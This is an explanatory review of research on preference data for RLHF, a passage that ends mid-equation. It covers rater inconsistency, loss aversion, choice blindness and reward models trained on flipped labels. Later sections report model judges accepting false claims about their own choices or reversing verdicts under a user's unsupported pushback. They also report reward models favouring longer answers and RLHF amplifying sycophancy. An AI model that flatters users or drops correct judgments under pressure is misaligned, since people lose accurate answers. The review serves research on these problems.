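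People also disagree when they use the same format, and here 13 workers gave the scores and a different 13 made the comparisons. Bansal and colleagues found that when a fourth worker compared the same answers as three others, the fourth agreed with the majority 62.7% of the time, counting a tie against a preference as half an agreement. Counted the same way, the two formats agree 40.6 + 45/2 = 63.1% of the time. So changing the format caused about as much disagreement as changing the worker.

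This doesn't rule out an effect of format. The 63.1% is the agreement between the combined judgments of two groups of three workers, which should be higher than the agreement between a group's combined judgment and a single worker's. That difference could hide a moderate effect.

In a further test, people saw both answers together and scored each from 1 to 7. In 58% of 500 pairs, these scores ranked the answers differently from scores given to each answer alone. The scale was the same both times, so it can't be the cause. Having a second answer to compare with may matter more, as in Hsee's experiments with dictionaries. But many ties and ordinary disagreement probably inflate the 58% figure too.

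GPT-3.5 was also inconsistent when it both scored and compared the answers. Its scores and comparisons matched for 42% of pairs. Differences between people can't explain the mismatches, because the same model made both kinds of judgment. Again, most of the mismatches involved ties, and it picked opposite winners in only 9% of pairs.

It isn't clear what raters do differently when they score a single answer and when they compare two. Bansal and colleagues state in their abstract that people give denser answers higher scores but prefer accuracy when they compare. In their worked example, however, people who compared two answers favoured the denser one, and people who scored that answer alone marked it down for its density.

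The format in which people rate answers can affect which training method looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on comparisons by GPT-3.5 and another on its scores, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers from a language model. They measured how often people judged the picks better than another model's answers. When people compared answers directly, the comparison-trained reward model raised this win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the score-trained one by 5.3. When people scored the answers one at a time, the gains were nearly equal, at 4.3 points for the comparison-trained model and 5.0 for the score-trained one.

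### Do ratings reflect a preference at all?

Ghafouri and colleagues raise a more basic problem, which is that a rater may have no preference to measure. They sort ratings into four kinds and recommend a different treatment for each. The last column shows how they classified 44 cases in which a PRISM participant gave the same answer different scores.

| Kind of rating | What it means | Recommended treatment | PRISM cases |
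|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no view but has to answer | Leave it out or give it less weight | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret with caution | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misread the answer or misunderstood the task | Fix the task or screen the raters | 4 |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, though perhaps an unsettled one | Train on it | 1 |

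To tell these apart, a developer can repeat a question, reword it, reorder the answer options or compare a rater's positions on related items. Different answers to a repeated question suggest a non-attitude, and different answers to a reworded one suggest a constructed preference.

These consistency checks don't detect raters who consistently interpret the question in their own way. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can pass every check and still disagree.

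Ghafouri and colleagues tested their ideas on PRISM, in which people scored chatbot answers, and on PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be to answer various requests. They looked for pairs of similar items that the same person had rated and called a pair inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

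These rates are less alarming than they sound. Ghafouri and colleagues chose 15 points because it is about one standard deviation of the differences between a person's ratings in these datasets. If these differences follow a bell curve around zero, about 32% of them will be more than one standard deviation from zero. On PRISM's unnumbered slider, a random error of about 8 points in each score would be enough to put 20% of repeated scores at least 15 points apart. Kirk and colleagues, who built PRISM, warn that scoring on a scale adds some noise to each person's ratings.

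Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. This is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 20%, and it may come from a larger pool of 43,933 similar pairs in an appendix. Each PRISM conversation has up to four answers to the opening message, which form up to six pairs, or about 48,000 in total. If the larger pool is mainly these pairs, the 56% mostly reflects people giving different scores to different answers, as PRISM asked them to do.

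### The same answer, scored 10, 50 and 100

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed down the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM. The prompts were identical in 135 pairs, but the answers were identical in only 65, and in 44 the answers also came from the same model. In just over half of the original pairs, the rater had seen two different answers, so the different scores may have been justified.

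Scores in these 44 pairs differ by 35 points on average. But Ghafouri and colleagues selected the pairs because their scores differed by at least 15 points, so the pairs don't show how often people contradict themselves when they see the same answer twice. The researchers acknowledge that they can't estimate how common each kind of rating is because of their selection.

In the most extreme case, a user wrote "Hello", the model replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and the user gave this same reply scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classify these scores as non-attitudes because they can't think of any preference that would lead someone to use the whole scale for a routine greeting. If each pair of scores counts as a case, this user accounts for three of the 44.

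PRISM's design suggests other explanations. Because people scored the opening answers side by side, a plain greeting may have looked dull next to a warm and funny one, but excellent next to a reply that made no sense. Someone with stable tastes could therefore give the same greeting 10 in one conversation and 100 in another. This would be reference dependence, not the absence of a preference. The top-scoring model continued the conversation, so some people may also have exaggerated their scores to keep the model they liked.

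Some of the repeated scores may come from a single screen, because the two answers in each later turn come from the same model and may sometimes be identical. In one of the 44 cases, a reply to a thank-you message mentions tips on investing the user's money, and its two scores are 100 and 50. A reply this specific is unlikely to appear in two separate conversations. If the rater saw both copies at once, they may have assumed the two had to differ.

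Inattention is a simpler explanation. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies vary with the wording and type of content, and also occur among people who pass attention checks and rate unambiguous items consistently. But this reply doesn't fit the PRISM cases well, because all 25 non-attitudes involve greetings, thanks, facts and similar content, which an attentive person should find easiest to rate consistently. The researchers also suspect inattention in the measurement artifacts. One rater gave scores of 47 and 1 to an answer that only repeated the user's message.

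The two explanations have different consequences for training. If the rater wasn't paying attention, the scores are noise that more data will average out. If the other answers on the screen caused the difference, the scores are misleading as absolute measures of quality, but the order of the answers on each screen is still informative, so a reward model that learns only from comparisons within a screen would lose little.

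### Similar requests, different harm ratings

PluriHarms can be used to test the effect of wording, although the wording varies in the request being judged, not in the question to the rater. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, a person's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for instructions on running a nuclear reactor dangerously.

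The result comes from only three pairs of requests, which a single researcher judged to be equivalent. In the reactor pair, one request mentions ignoring alarms, and the other is about maximising power while suppressing automatic shutdown. People rated the request about alarms 15 points more harmful on average, which could be a framing effect or a response to a real difference in content. In a pair about finding weaknesses in software, only one request says that the person won't exploit them. In the last pair, one request asks what degrees Goldman Sachs executives usually have, and the other asks about the CEO's own education.

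Ghafouri and colleagues reply that they tried to be conservative and treated requests as equivalent only if they judged the underlying request identical. They accept that others could disagree and that independent coders would strengthen the result.

The average ratings are reassuring for anyone who trains a model on ratings from many people. In the software pair, 22% of people rated the two requests more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 48 and 49. People disagreed about which version was more harmful, so the differences largely cancelled out. Only the reactor pair shows a substantial shift in one direction.

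In four other pairs, the researchers expected one request to be rated more harmful, for example because it was more graphic. In 7.9% of cases, people rated that request more than 15 points lower than the other. One person gave 100 to a request for a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as a sign of a non-attitude but can't rule out that the person misunderstood the scale.

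They also surveyed 15 people. For two pairs of reworded requests, the average ratings differed by 17.7 points, and the difference was statistically significant for one pair. Some items kept the prompt and answer identical and changed only the question, from how much people "like" the answer to how much they "prefer" it. This would be a cleaner test of wording, but the reported results cover only the harm ratings.

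### Are consistent raters stricter?

Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of PluriHarms raters rated harm 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Inconsistency may therefore make the data more permissive as well as noisier, but the finding depends on how they measured consistency.

They sorted the requests into topics, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated this ratio for each person and topic:

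inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the topic / variance of random sets of the same person's ratings

A ratio near 1 means knowing the topic barely helps predict how the person will rate a request. A low ratio means the person gives similar ratings to requests on the same topic, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as a sign of stable preferences.

But requests on the same topic can differ a lot in how harmful they are. Suppose five requests about privacy range from trivial to dangerous. A careful rater might give them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, while someone who reacts only to the topic might give all five 90. If the two raters' ratings vary equally across all topics, the ratio makes the careful rater look inconsistent. Blanket judgments could also raise a person's average harm rating, which would produce the 13-point gap without any unstable preferences.

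Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They simulated panels of five raters and compared three groups. Verdicts changed for 17 prompts when the panel came only from the more consistent half of raters, and for 11 when it came only from the less consistent half. Only the first count measures the effect of removing inconsistent raters, and it is 11.3% of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms. The reported figure seems to add the two counts, since 28 out of 150 is almost exactly 18.6%.

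Some close verdicts would change if the panel came from any half of the raters, so the researchers would need to compare their result with one from a random half to show that inconsistency is the cause.

Screening out inconsistent raters in advance would be hard, because age, income, politics, psychological traits and other characteristics explained almost none of the variation in the ratio.

### What Ghafouri and colleagues say to their critics

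Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a better statistical model of rater error would not absorb all these inconsistencies, because the four kinds of rating need different treatment. A response from someone with no view should be given no weight, while one that depends on wording is still informative if the wording stays fixed. They add that ordinary noise models don't predict that errors will lean towards permissive ratings, but this point depends on the disputed ratio.

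Another objection is that current training methods already work well enough. They respond that more data won't remove errors that depend on the wording or context. Their data show little evidence of such errors beyond the reactor pair. They accept that no one yet knows how common these problems are or whether filtering the ratings would improve a reward model.

They suggest that critics' concerns about expense could be met by starting with repeats of only 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 project.

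With a small change, this check could also test for reference dependence. The developer could show some of the repeated answers next to the same alternatives as before and others next to new ones. If a rater's scores change much more with new alternatives, the rater probably has a preference but is judging each answer against the others on the screen.

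## Are raters loss-averse about model answers, and what would that do to a reward model?

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of λ, the strength of loss aversion, from people's ratings of model text. Training methods such as KTO have a λ in their loss function, but developers choose its value. The nearest estimates come from language models choosing between gambles. Marks and Vollberg found values from 0.88 for GPT-4o mini to 1.585 for Llama 4 Maverick. Model judges might therefore be less loss-averse than people, if results from gambles carry over to text at all.

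We can still work out what loss aversion would do to a reward model, and how researchers could test for it.

### What would count as evidence

Raters punish some faults heavily, but they could do so without being loss-averse. A wrong dose in a medical answer could hurt someone, while a friendly closing line only pleases them, so a sensible rater with no loss aversion would take off many points for the dose and add few for the closing line. A fair test of loss aversion needs to compare how much scores change when the same quality improves or worsens by equal amounts.

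Even equal gains and losses in quality can mislead, because extra quality may be worth less and less. Suppose a user asks what to pack for a hike. Going from three useful items to five may help more than going from five to seven, whatever the user expected. A rater who is used to five items would then look loss-averse, because dropping to three would bother them more than rising to seven would please them.

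Moving the reference point can distinguish loss aversion from diminishing returns, because only loss aversion predicts an asymmetry that moves with it. If λ is 2.25 and a rater's reference point is five items, the step from three to five counts 2.25 times as much as the step from five to seven. If the reference point is three, both steps are gains and count equally. They also count equally if it is seven, because both are then losses. Diminishing returns would give the same ratio between the steps at all three reference points.

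A reference point can also create an asymmetry without loss aversion (λ = 1). Most raters expect perfect spelling, so a misspelling lowers the score but correct spelling can't raise it.

### Why scores are a poor measure

Psychologists have had trouble measuring loss aversion with rating scales. Mellers, Yin and Berman (2021), in *Reconciling Loss Aversion and Gain Seeking*, describe a study in which 151 people imagined a coin flip for $200 and rated their feelings from −5 to +5. On average, they rated winning 4.26 and losing −3.54, so the gain looks stronger. But they had rated their mood beforehand at 1.34, so winning was a rise of 2.92 and losing was a fall of 4.88. The data imply a λ of about 0.8 if researchers assume people start at zero, and 1.7 if they measure the starting point.

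The starting point can even reverse the result. People who imagined a 20-minute commute reacted 1.9 times as strongly to 20 extra minutes as to 20 fewer, while people who imagined a 40-minute commute reacted only about half as strongly. Mellers and colleagues found the same pattern when the reference point was an expected course grade. If raters behave like this, they would be loss-averse about a chatbot they expect to be good, but would react more strongly to gains than to losses with one they expect to be bad.

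A simpler explanation is that the scale leaves less room to reward merits than to penalize faults. A rater who gives a typical answer 6 out of 7 can add only one point for a merit but can take off five for a fault. Mellers and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, because the average ratings weren't at the ends of the scale. But people may also avoid extreme scores, which would compress their ratings before they reach the ends. In three studies, Mellers and Yin (2023, *Reference Point Theory*) found that feelings about reference points, options and outcomes help predict risky choices, which suggests that the ratings reflect more than how people use a scale.

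The type of question also affects whether loss aversion shows up. McGraw and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Gains and Losses*, argue that people naturally judge losses against other losses and gains against other gains, which can hide a difference between the two. Their participants gave nearly identical ratings to the pleasure of winning $200 and the pain of losing it, but when asked to compare the two directly, most said the loss would feel more intense. In the commute study and others like it, people making direct comparisons gave losses more weight than gains, whether the starting point was good or bad. Asking raters to compare answers is therefore probably a better way to look for loss aversion than asking them to score each one.

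### How much faults cost a model answer

The most relevant data on model answers come from *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). One group of crowdworkers checked 900 texts, most of them by language models, for ten kinds of error. Another group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how many points each kind of error took off the score.

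Refusing a reasonable request lowered ratings the most. Factual errors and misrepresenting information from the request lowered them much less. Harmful content had no measurable effect, but fewer than 1% of the texts contained any.

These weights can't show whether raters are loss-averse because the list contains faults but no merits to compare them with. Raters who aren't loss-averse (λ = 1) would also mark refusals down heavily, since a refusal gives the user nothing.

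The low weight of factual errors doesn't show that raters tolerate them, either, because a rater has to notice an error to count it as a loss. In a follow-up experiment, crowdworkers marked factual errors in 4.3% of ordinary answers, while the researchers found them in 20.3% of a sample they checked carefully. When the model was told to sound authoritative, the crowdworkers' figure fell to 2.2% and the researchers' rose to 24.6%.

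One obvious fault can also make raters see other faults. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers correctly rated these answers as less relevant, but also as less factual, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false. A planted fault could therefore lower a rating more than an equal merit would raise it, because the fault spoils the rater's impression of the whole answer.

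When people checked for a list of errors first, their overall scores were more closely related to almost every error on the list. If the list had raised their reference point to a faultless answer, their scores should also have fallen. But the average across the five sources of text fell only from 3.65 to 3.59, so the list seems to have affected which texts lost points more than how harshly people scored.

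Each text in this experiment appeared beside texts from the other four sources, so a reanalysis may be able to check whether an error lowers a text's rating more when the neighbouring text doesn't contain it. If so, that would be evidence of reference dependence in ratings of model text, though not an estimate of λ.

### Falling short of the best possible

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, tested whether people judge behaviour against the best that was possible. They taught crowdworkers a game in which a delivery van moves around a grid. Each move costs money, reaching the destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep costs $50. Fifty people then compared pairs of short clips of the van, giving 1,812 preferences.

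The usual model assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox and colleagues propose that people prefer the clip with less regret:

regret = best total available at the start − (reward during the clip + best total available at the end)

P(clip 1 preferred) = σ(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1)

Suppose a van could earn 40 from its starting point. It loses 3 over three moves and reaches a square from which it could earn 43, so its regret is 40 − (−3 + 43) = 0. Another van starts in the same place and also loses 3, but it drives the wrong way and ends where it could earn only 37, so its regret is 6. Both clips have a reward of −3, so the usual model predicts that raters will choose each equally often, while the regret model predicts that they will strongly favour the first van.

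The regret model predicted people's choices better than the usual model did. Its average loss on held-out preferences was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the usual model and 0.69 for guessing. This means it typically assigned a probability of about 57% to the choice a person made, against 54% for the usual model. The improvement is modest, but it suggests that people consider what the van could have done as well as where it ended up.

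The experiment can't estimate λ, because the reference point is the best possible play and no clip can beat it. Every clip is either at the reference point or a loss, so λ would multiply every regret by the same number. A higher rationality weight w, which means that people follow the true difference more closely, would have the same effect. To estimate λ, an experiment needs gains as well as losses.

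The regret model also has no advantage in the simplest chatbot comparison. Both candidates answer the same prompt, so the best possible result is the same for both and cancels out. Knox and colleagues note that, without chance events, the two models make identical predictions when both clips start in the same place and run to the end of the task. Regret could matter more for unfinished work. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* applies it to partial reasoning, assuming that people judge an unfinished attempt by imagining where it will lead.

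Expectations can also change judgments for a sensible reason unrelated to loss aversion. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) showed one group a video of a simulated self-driving car driving well, a second group a video of one crashing, and a third group no video. All three groups, with 46 people in each, then chose between clips of fast and cautious driving. The group that saw the crash favored caution somewhat more than the group that saw good driving (p = 0.015), but neither differed clearly from the group that saw no video. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence.

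A cautious route really is better for a bad driver, so preferring one need not reflect a shift in the reference point, though it could look like one. Similarly, a rater who has caught a chatbot inventing facts may prefer an answer with sources because they no longer trust the chatbot.

### Search engines and simulated robot users

Among the tasks in which researchers have studied reference points, web search is probably the closest to chatbot use. Liu and Han (2020), in *Investigating Reference Dependence Effects on User Search Interaction and Satisfaction*, analysed 1,840 search sessions and found that users' satisfaction was associated with gains and losses relative to reference points. These associations don't prove that the reference points affected satisfaction.

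Chen, Liu and Sakai (2023), in *A Reference-Dependent Model for Web Search Evaluation*, turned the idea into a formula for the chance that a user continues from the result in place i to the next one:

chance of continuing = (1 + i − relevance) / (2 + i − relevance + reference)

Relevance runs from 0 to 1, and the reference could be the best result so far or the average of the earlier ones. For a third result with a relevance of 0.5, the chance is 78% if the reference is 0 and 64% if it is 1. With a suitable reference point, quality measures based on this formula tracked users' satisfaction better than most standard measures. Chen and colleagues justify the formula by loss aversion, but it has no λ and treats results above and below the reference the same, so it supports reference dependence more than loss aversion.

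*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did include λ, but its users were simulated. A robot moved among pedestrians, and each of its actions could have several outcomes, including a collision. Some users valued an action by its expected utility, the average value of its outcomes. Others followed prospect theory, with λ set to 2.25 or 3. The researchers trained one learning program that assumed expected utility and another that allowed for prospect theory.

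Each program did better with the users it was designed for. The expected-utility program kept choosing worse actions for users who followed prospect theory, even with more data. The other program's extra flexibility was a handicap with users who didn't. The simulated users also gave too much weight to rare events, so the result can't be attributed to loss aversion alone. The simulations also don't show whether prospect theory or expected utility better fits real raters.

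### One quality, three margins

Suppose λ is 2.25 and the value function has no curvature, so each point above the reference point adds 1 and each point below it subtracts 2.25. A rater compares two answers worth 6 and 4 on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Reference point | Value of the better answer | Value of the worse answer | Difference | Chance that the better one wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 88% |
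| 5 | 1 | −2.25 | 3.25 | 96% |
| 7 | −2.25 | −6.75 | 4.5 | 99% |

The better answer is more likely to win at all three reference points, but a Bradley-Terry fit would give a different reward margin for the same pair at each one. If the data mixed the three reference points equally, the better answer would win about 94% of the time and the reward model would learn a margin of about 2.8.

If every answer were above every rater's reference point, λ would have no effect. If every answer were below it, λ would multiply all the margins by the same factor, and the developer could compensate by raising the penalty β in training. The distortion is harder to correct when reference points vary with the prompt. Users may expect more from a chatbot when they ask for a capital city than when they ask for a poem. The reward model would then learn larger margins for capital cities than for poems, even if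 the differences in quality were the same, and no single value of β would correct both.

### Two qualities, two winners

Now suppose answer A scores 8 on accuracy and 4 on warmth, while answer B scores 5 on accuracy and 6 on warmth. A point of accuracy is worth as much as a point of warmth, and the rater judges each quality separately against the previous answer.

If the previous answer was like A, A is worth 0 and B is worth −4.75, because B's 3-point loss in accuracy counts as −6.75 and its 2-point gain in warmth counts as +2. If the previous answer was like B, B is worth 0 and A is worth −1.5, because A's 3-point gain in accuracy counts as +3 and its 2-point loss in warmth counts as −4.5.

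| Previous answer (accuracy, warmth) | Winner with λ = 2.25 | Winner with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Like A (8, 4) | A by 4.75 | A by 1 |
| Like B (5, 6) | B by 1.5 | A by 1 |
| Poor at both (3, 3) | A by 1 | A by 1 |
| Excellent at both (9, 9) | A by 2.25 | A by 1 |

The winner changes only if the previous answer was like B and λ is above 1.5, the ratio of A's advantage in accuracy to its disadvantage in warmth. With a λ of 1.3, at the low end of the estimates from gambles, A would still win by 0.4 after an answer like B. Loss aversion is therefore most likely to change the winner when the trade-off is close. If raters form one overall impression instead of judging each quality separately, the winner doesn't change.

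### Labels that seem to contradict each other

A single careful rater with stable tastes could prefer answer A to answer B in one record and B to A in another, for the same prompt, after reading different earlier answers each time. A developer who found both records in a dataset would probably blame carelessness or differences in taste.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this kind of missing information hidden context. It proves that, with hidden context, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating the alternatives. The ranking therefore depends on how often people prefer an answer and may not reflect how strongly they prefer it.

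In the example with two qualities, suppose 30% of comparisons follow an answer like A and 70% follow one like B. A wins about 99% of the first group and 18% of the second, or 43% overall, so the reward model would score B about 0.3 points higher. Yet the average difference in value favours A by about 0.4 points, because the raters who prefer A prefer it much more strongly than the others prefer B.

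A reward model that receives the whole conversation could learn to favour candidates that resemble the previous answer, but it can't learn the same preference for earlier items in a rater's queue because its input doesn't include them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest training the reward model to predict a range of possible scores for each answer. A wide range would be a sign that something unrecorded may be affecting the judgments, but it wouldn't show whether the cause was a reference point, a difference between raters or a change in the instructions. Deleting the contradictory pairs would be worse, because those are the pairs that could reveal loss aversion.

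### An experiment that would estimate λ

Researchers could estimate λ by giving every rater the same two candidate answers and varying only what the raters read first. As in the example, A would be more accurate and B warmer. Raters would get a short list of the correct facts, because they miss many errors without help.

Each rater would first read an answer to an unrelated question and then choose between A and B. The researchers would randomly assign the first answer to be like A, like B or poor at both. In the last group, both candidates are better than the first answer in every way, so λ plays no part. Suppose A wins 60% of the choices in that group. With the same gaps of 3 points in accuracy and 2 in warmth, A's share in each group should be:

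| λ | After an answer poor at both | After an answer like A | After an answer like B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1.3 | 60% | 68% | 54% |
| 2.25 | 60% | 87% | 35% |

About 180 raters per group, each making one choice, would give an 80% chance of detecting a λ of 1.3 from the difference between the last two columns.

To turn the shares into an estimate, let L be the natural logarithm of A's share divided by B's share. Then

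(L after A − L after B) / (L after A + L after B) = 5(λ − 1) / (λ + 1)

With shares of 68% and 54%, L is 0.75 and 0.16, the left side is 0.65, and λ is 1.3. The rationality weight cancels out, so careless choices don't bias the estimate as long as both groups are equally careless. The 5 comes from the gaps of 3 and 2, and researchers would have to measure the real gaps, for example by having more raters compare versions of the candidates that differ in only one quality.

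Reading an accurate answer like A could also lead raters to favour A by reminding them that accuracy matters, even without loss aversion. To check this, a fourth group could first read an answer that is as warm as B but full of obvious mistakes. The mistakes should also remind raters about accuracy, which would help A. Loss aversion predicts the same result as after an answer like B, because neither candidate's accuracy would count as a loss in either case.

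Raters might also become suspicious of an assistant that has just made mistakes. Telling them that a different assistant wrote the first answer would reduce this problem, but might make them less likely to use that answer as a reference point.

If the first answer had no effect, λ could still be above 1. Raters might be comparing both candidates with what they expect from chatbots in general, and one answer may not be enough to change those expectations. The researchers could ask raters beforehand how accurate and how warm they expect the answers to be, then check whether those expectations predict their choices.

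## What do models absorb if these effects are left in the data?

Shifts in raters' judgments can reach a finished model in three ways. The reward model can learn an artefact, such as giving higher scores to longer answers. The policy can learn to suit raters' asymmetric judgments, for example by avoiding the faults that raters notice. Or the policy can show the same bias in its own choices, for example by turning down a good bet because it might lose. There is decent evidence that reward models learn artefacts and that training amplifies a bias in the reward, but very little evidence that loss-averse raters have produced loss-averse models.

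### Raters who don't notice a switched choice

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters would notice if someone switched their choices. The method comes from research on "choice blindness", in which people chose between two faces and then explained their choice while looking at the face they had rejected. People in that earlier research caught only 13% of the switches.

In Wu's version, 50 online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from HH-RLHF, the dataset that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. After ten of the comparisons, a new page showed only the chosen answer and asked the worker to explain the choice. On four of those ten pages, the software secretly showed the rejected answer instead, under the words "You selected this response as the better one."

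Workers objected to 18 of the 200 switches, so 91% went undetected. Of the 50 workers, 39 never objected. One worker had picked a sensible answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then switched this for the other answer, which describes Lucifer as a planet, and the worker praised its "specific and accurate information".

The experiment shows that raters are poor at monitoring their own choices. It doesn't show that 91% of labels are wrong, because the software had recorded the worker's real preference before the switch. An ordinary project would have trained on those original choices, which may have been sound.

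Even that may be overstated. Wu sorted the explanations by which answer they described:

| What the explanation described | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The switch itself | 18 | 9% |
| The answer the worker had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The answer on the screen | 42 | 21% |
| Nothing specific to either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

The 69 explanations that fit the original choice may come from workers who wrote from memory and barely looked at the page. Nine workers described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards but had not objected during the task. Language models did most of the sorting of explanations, and it is not always clear whether an explanation is vague or specific.

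The 42 explanations that defended a rejected answer are the strongest evidence for constructed preferences, since those workers gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. They also show that asking raters to explain their choices is a weak check on their labels. Developers can't count on raters to catch a software error that swaps labels, either. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that was discovered only months after release, when someone inspected the data by hand. Correcting the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples.

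### Model judges under the same test

Wu gave 15 language models a similar test on 200 pairs. Each model chose an answer and explained why, and Wu then calmly told it that it had chosen the other answer. Nine models accepted this false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%.

This was an easy test, because the model's own explanation was still in the prompt. When the first reply contained only the letter of the chosen answer, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Three other models also did significantly worse, and six stayed near perfect.

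In another condition, the message named the right choice but added that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median acceptance rate was 91.4% among 13 models, after a coding error spoiled the condition for two others. Some willingness to reconsider is reasonable on close pairs like these, where Wu's human workers agreed with the dataset's labels only 56% of the time. But a user's unsupported opinion is weak evidence and shouldn't reverse nine out of ten verdicts.

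All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. A developer who replaces human raters with a model judge should still keep other people's opinions out of the judge's prompt.

### What flipped labels do to a reward model

To test how unreliable labels affect training, Wu swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of the 160,800 training comparisons in HH-RLHF. He then trained reward models on the altered data, starting from two language models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma (2 billion), and tested them on 8,552 unaltered comparisons.

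Flipping 16.3% of the labels for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma halved the average reward margin. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score, changed little at first. The table shows the results for DeBERTa.

| Labels flipped | Drop in accuracy | Pairs ranked differently from the clean model | Correlation of length and reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | – | 0.16 |
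| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% | 0.15 |

The Bradley-Terry model explains why the margin and the accuracy come apart. If the better answer wins with probability p and a share s of the labels flip at random, the better answer now wins with probability

s + (1 − 2s) × p

Suppose the true score difference is 2, so that p is 88%. If a fifth of the labels are flipped, the better answer wins about 73% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of about 1, half the true margin. Because the better answer still wins most comparisons, a well-trained reward model still ranks it higher. Under this formula, the margin should halve at or before a flip rate of 25%. Gemma's 32.6% is higher, so real training doesn't follow the formula exactly.

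A smaller margin would do little harm by itself, since the developer could lower the penalty β to compensate. The ranking changes in the third column of the table are more worrying, because no choice of β corrects a wrong ranking. With 30% of labels flipped, accuracy dropped by less than five points, but the reward model ranked a fifth of the test pairs differently from the model trained on clean labels.

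Wu checked the consequences with best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The pick depends only on how the answers rank, so shrinkage can't affect it. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, had every reward model pick one, and scored the picks with the clean reward model. The clean model's picks scored 0.335 points higher than a random answer. This gain shrank as more labels were flipped and disappeared at 50%.

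The result at 50% was inevitable, because labels flipped half the time contain no information. The useless reward model's own scores still rose steadily with N. They could not have fallen, since the highest of 64 scores is never lower than the highest of the first 32. A developer who watched only those scores would think selection was working. The clean reward model is an imperfect measure of quality, so the loss to real users could be larger or smaller than measured.

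### Length fills the gap

The last column of the table shows the clearest case of a reward model relying on an artefact. Longer answers tended to get higher rewards even with clean labels, and this link was nearly twice as strong when 30% of the labels were flipped.

Wu reports that the correlation between answer length and the reward model's scores grows from 0.16 to 0.39, but the first figure is an ordinary correlation and the second is a rank correlation, which ignores how far apart the scores are. The ordinary correlation falls back to 0.15 at 50%, where the labels carry no information and the scores are all close to zero. Even so, the rank correlation shows that the reward model still ordered answers partly by length.

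Raters can't have taught the model to prefer long answers, because random labels favour long answers no more often than short ones. The preference must come from the underlying language model or from the training process. It may also explain why the useless model disagreed with the clean one on 44% of pairs rather than 50%, if both leaned towards longer answers. Weak labels therefore make the reward less precise and also let the reward model favour whatever it would have scored highly anyway.

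Ordinary reference dependence probably causes much less damage than this. In PRISM-X, the lean towards the last slot raises the chance of choosing that slot's answer over an equally good one from 50% to about 54%, while Wu had to flip at least a sixth of all labels to halve the margin. Those flips also added to the disagreement already in HH-RLHF. Commercial reward models are larger than these Gemma and DeBERTa models, and they may tolerate more flips if Gemma's advantage over DeBERTa reflects its size.

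Shifts could do more harm if they fall on close pairs, as the position effect seems to. When Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the signal nearly vanished, and DeBERTa ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the clean model. Flipping the 30% with the largest margins changed the ranking of only 23%. This is surprising, since labels on close pairs ought to contain the least information. Wu suggests that a reward model learns much of what it does from close pairs. Still, flipping every close pair is a much larger change than a position effect, which flips only a few.

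### How optimisation amplifies a tilt

Random label flips resemble carelessness. But when raters' judgments shift in the same direction, the reward model learns that shift as if it were quality, and policy training then reinforces it.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. Their main case is sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief, but the central result holds for any behaviour that an answer can show. Let p be the share of answers that show the behaviour before the policy step. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) among those answers and m₀ the average among the rest, with β as the penalty for drifting from the reference model. In the idealised version of the policy step, the new share is

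p × m₁ / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀)

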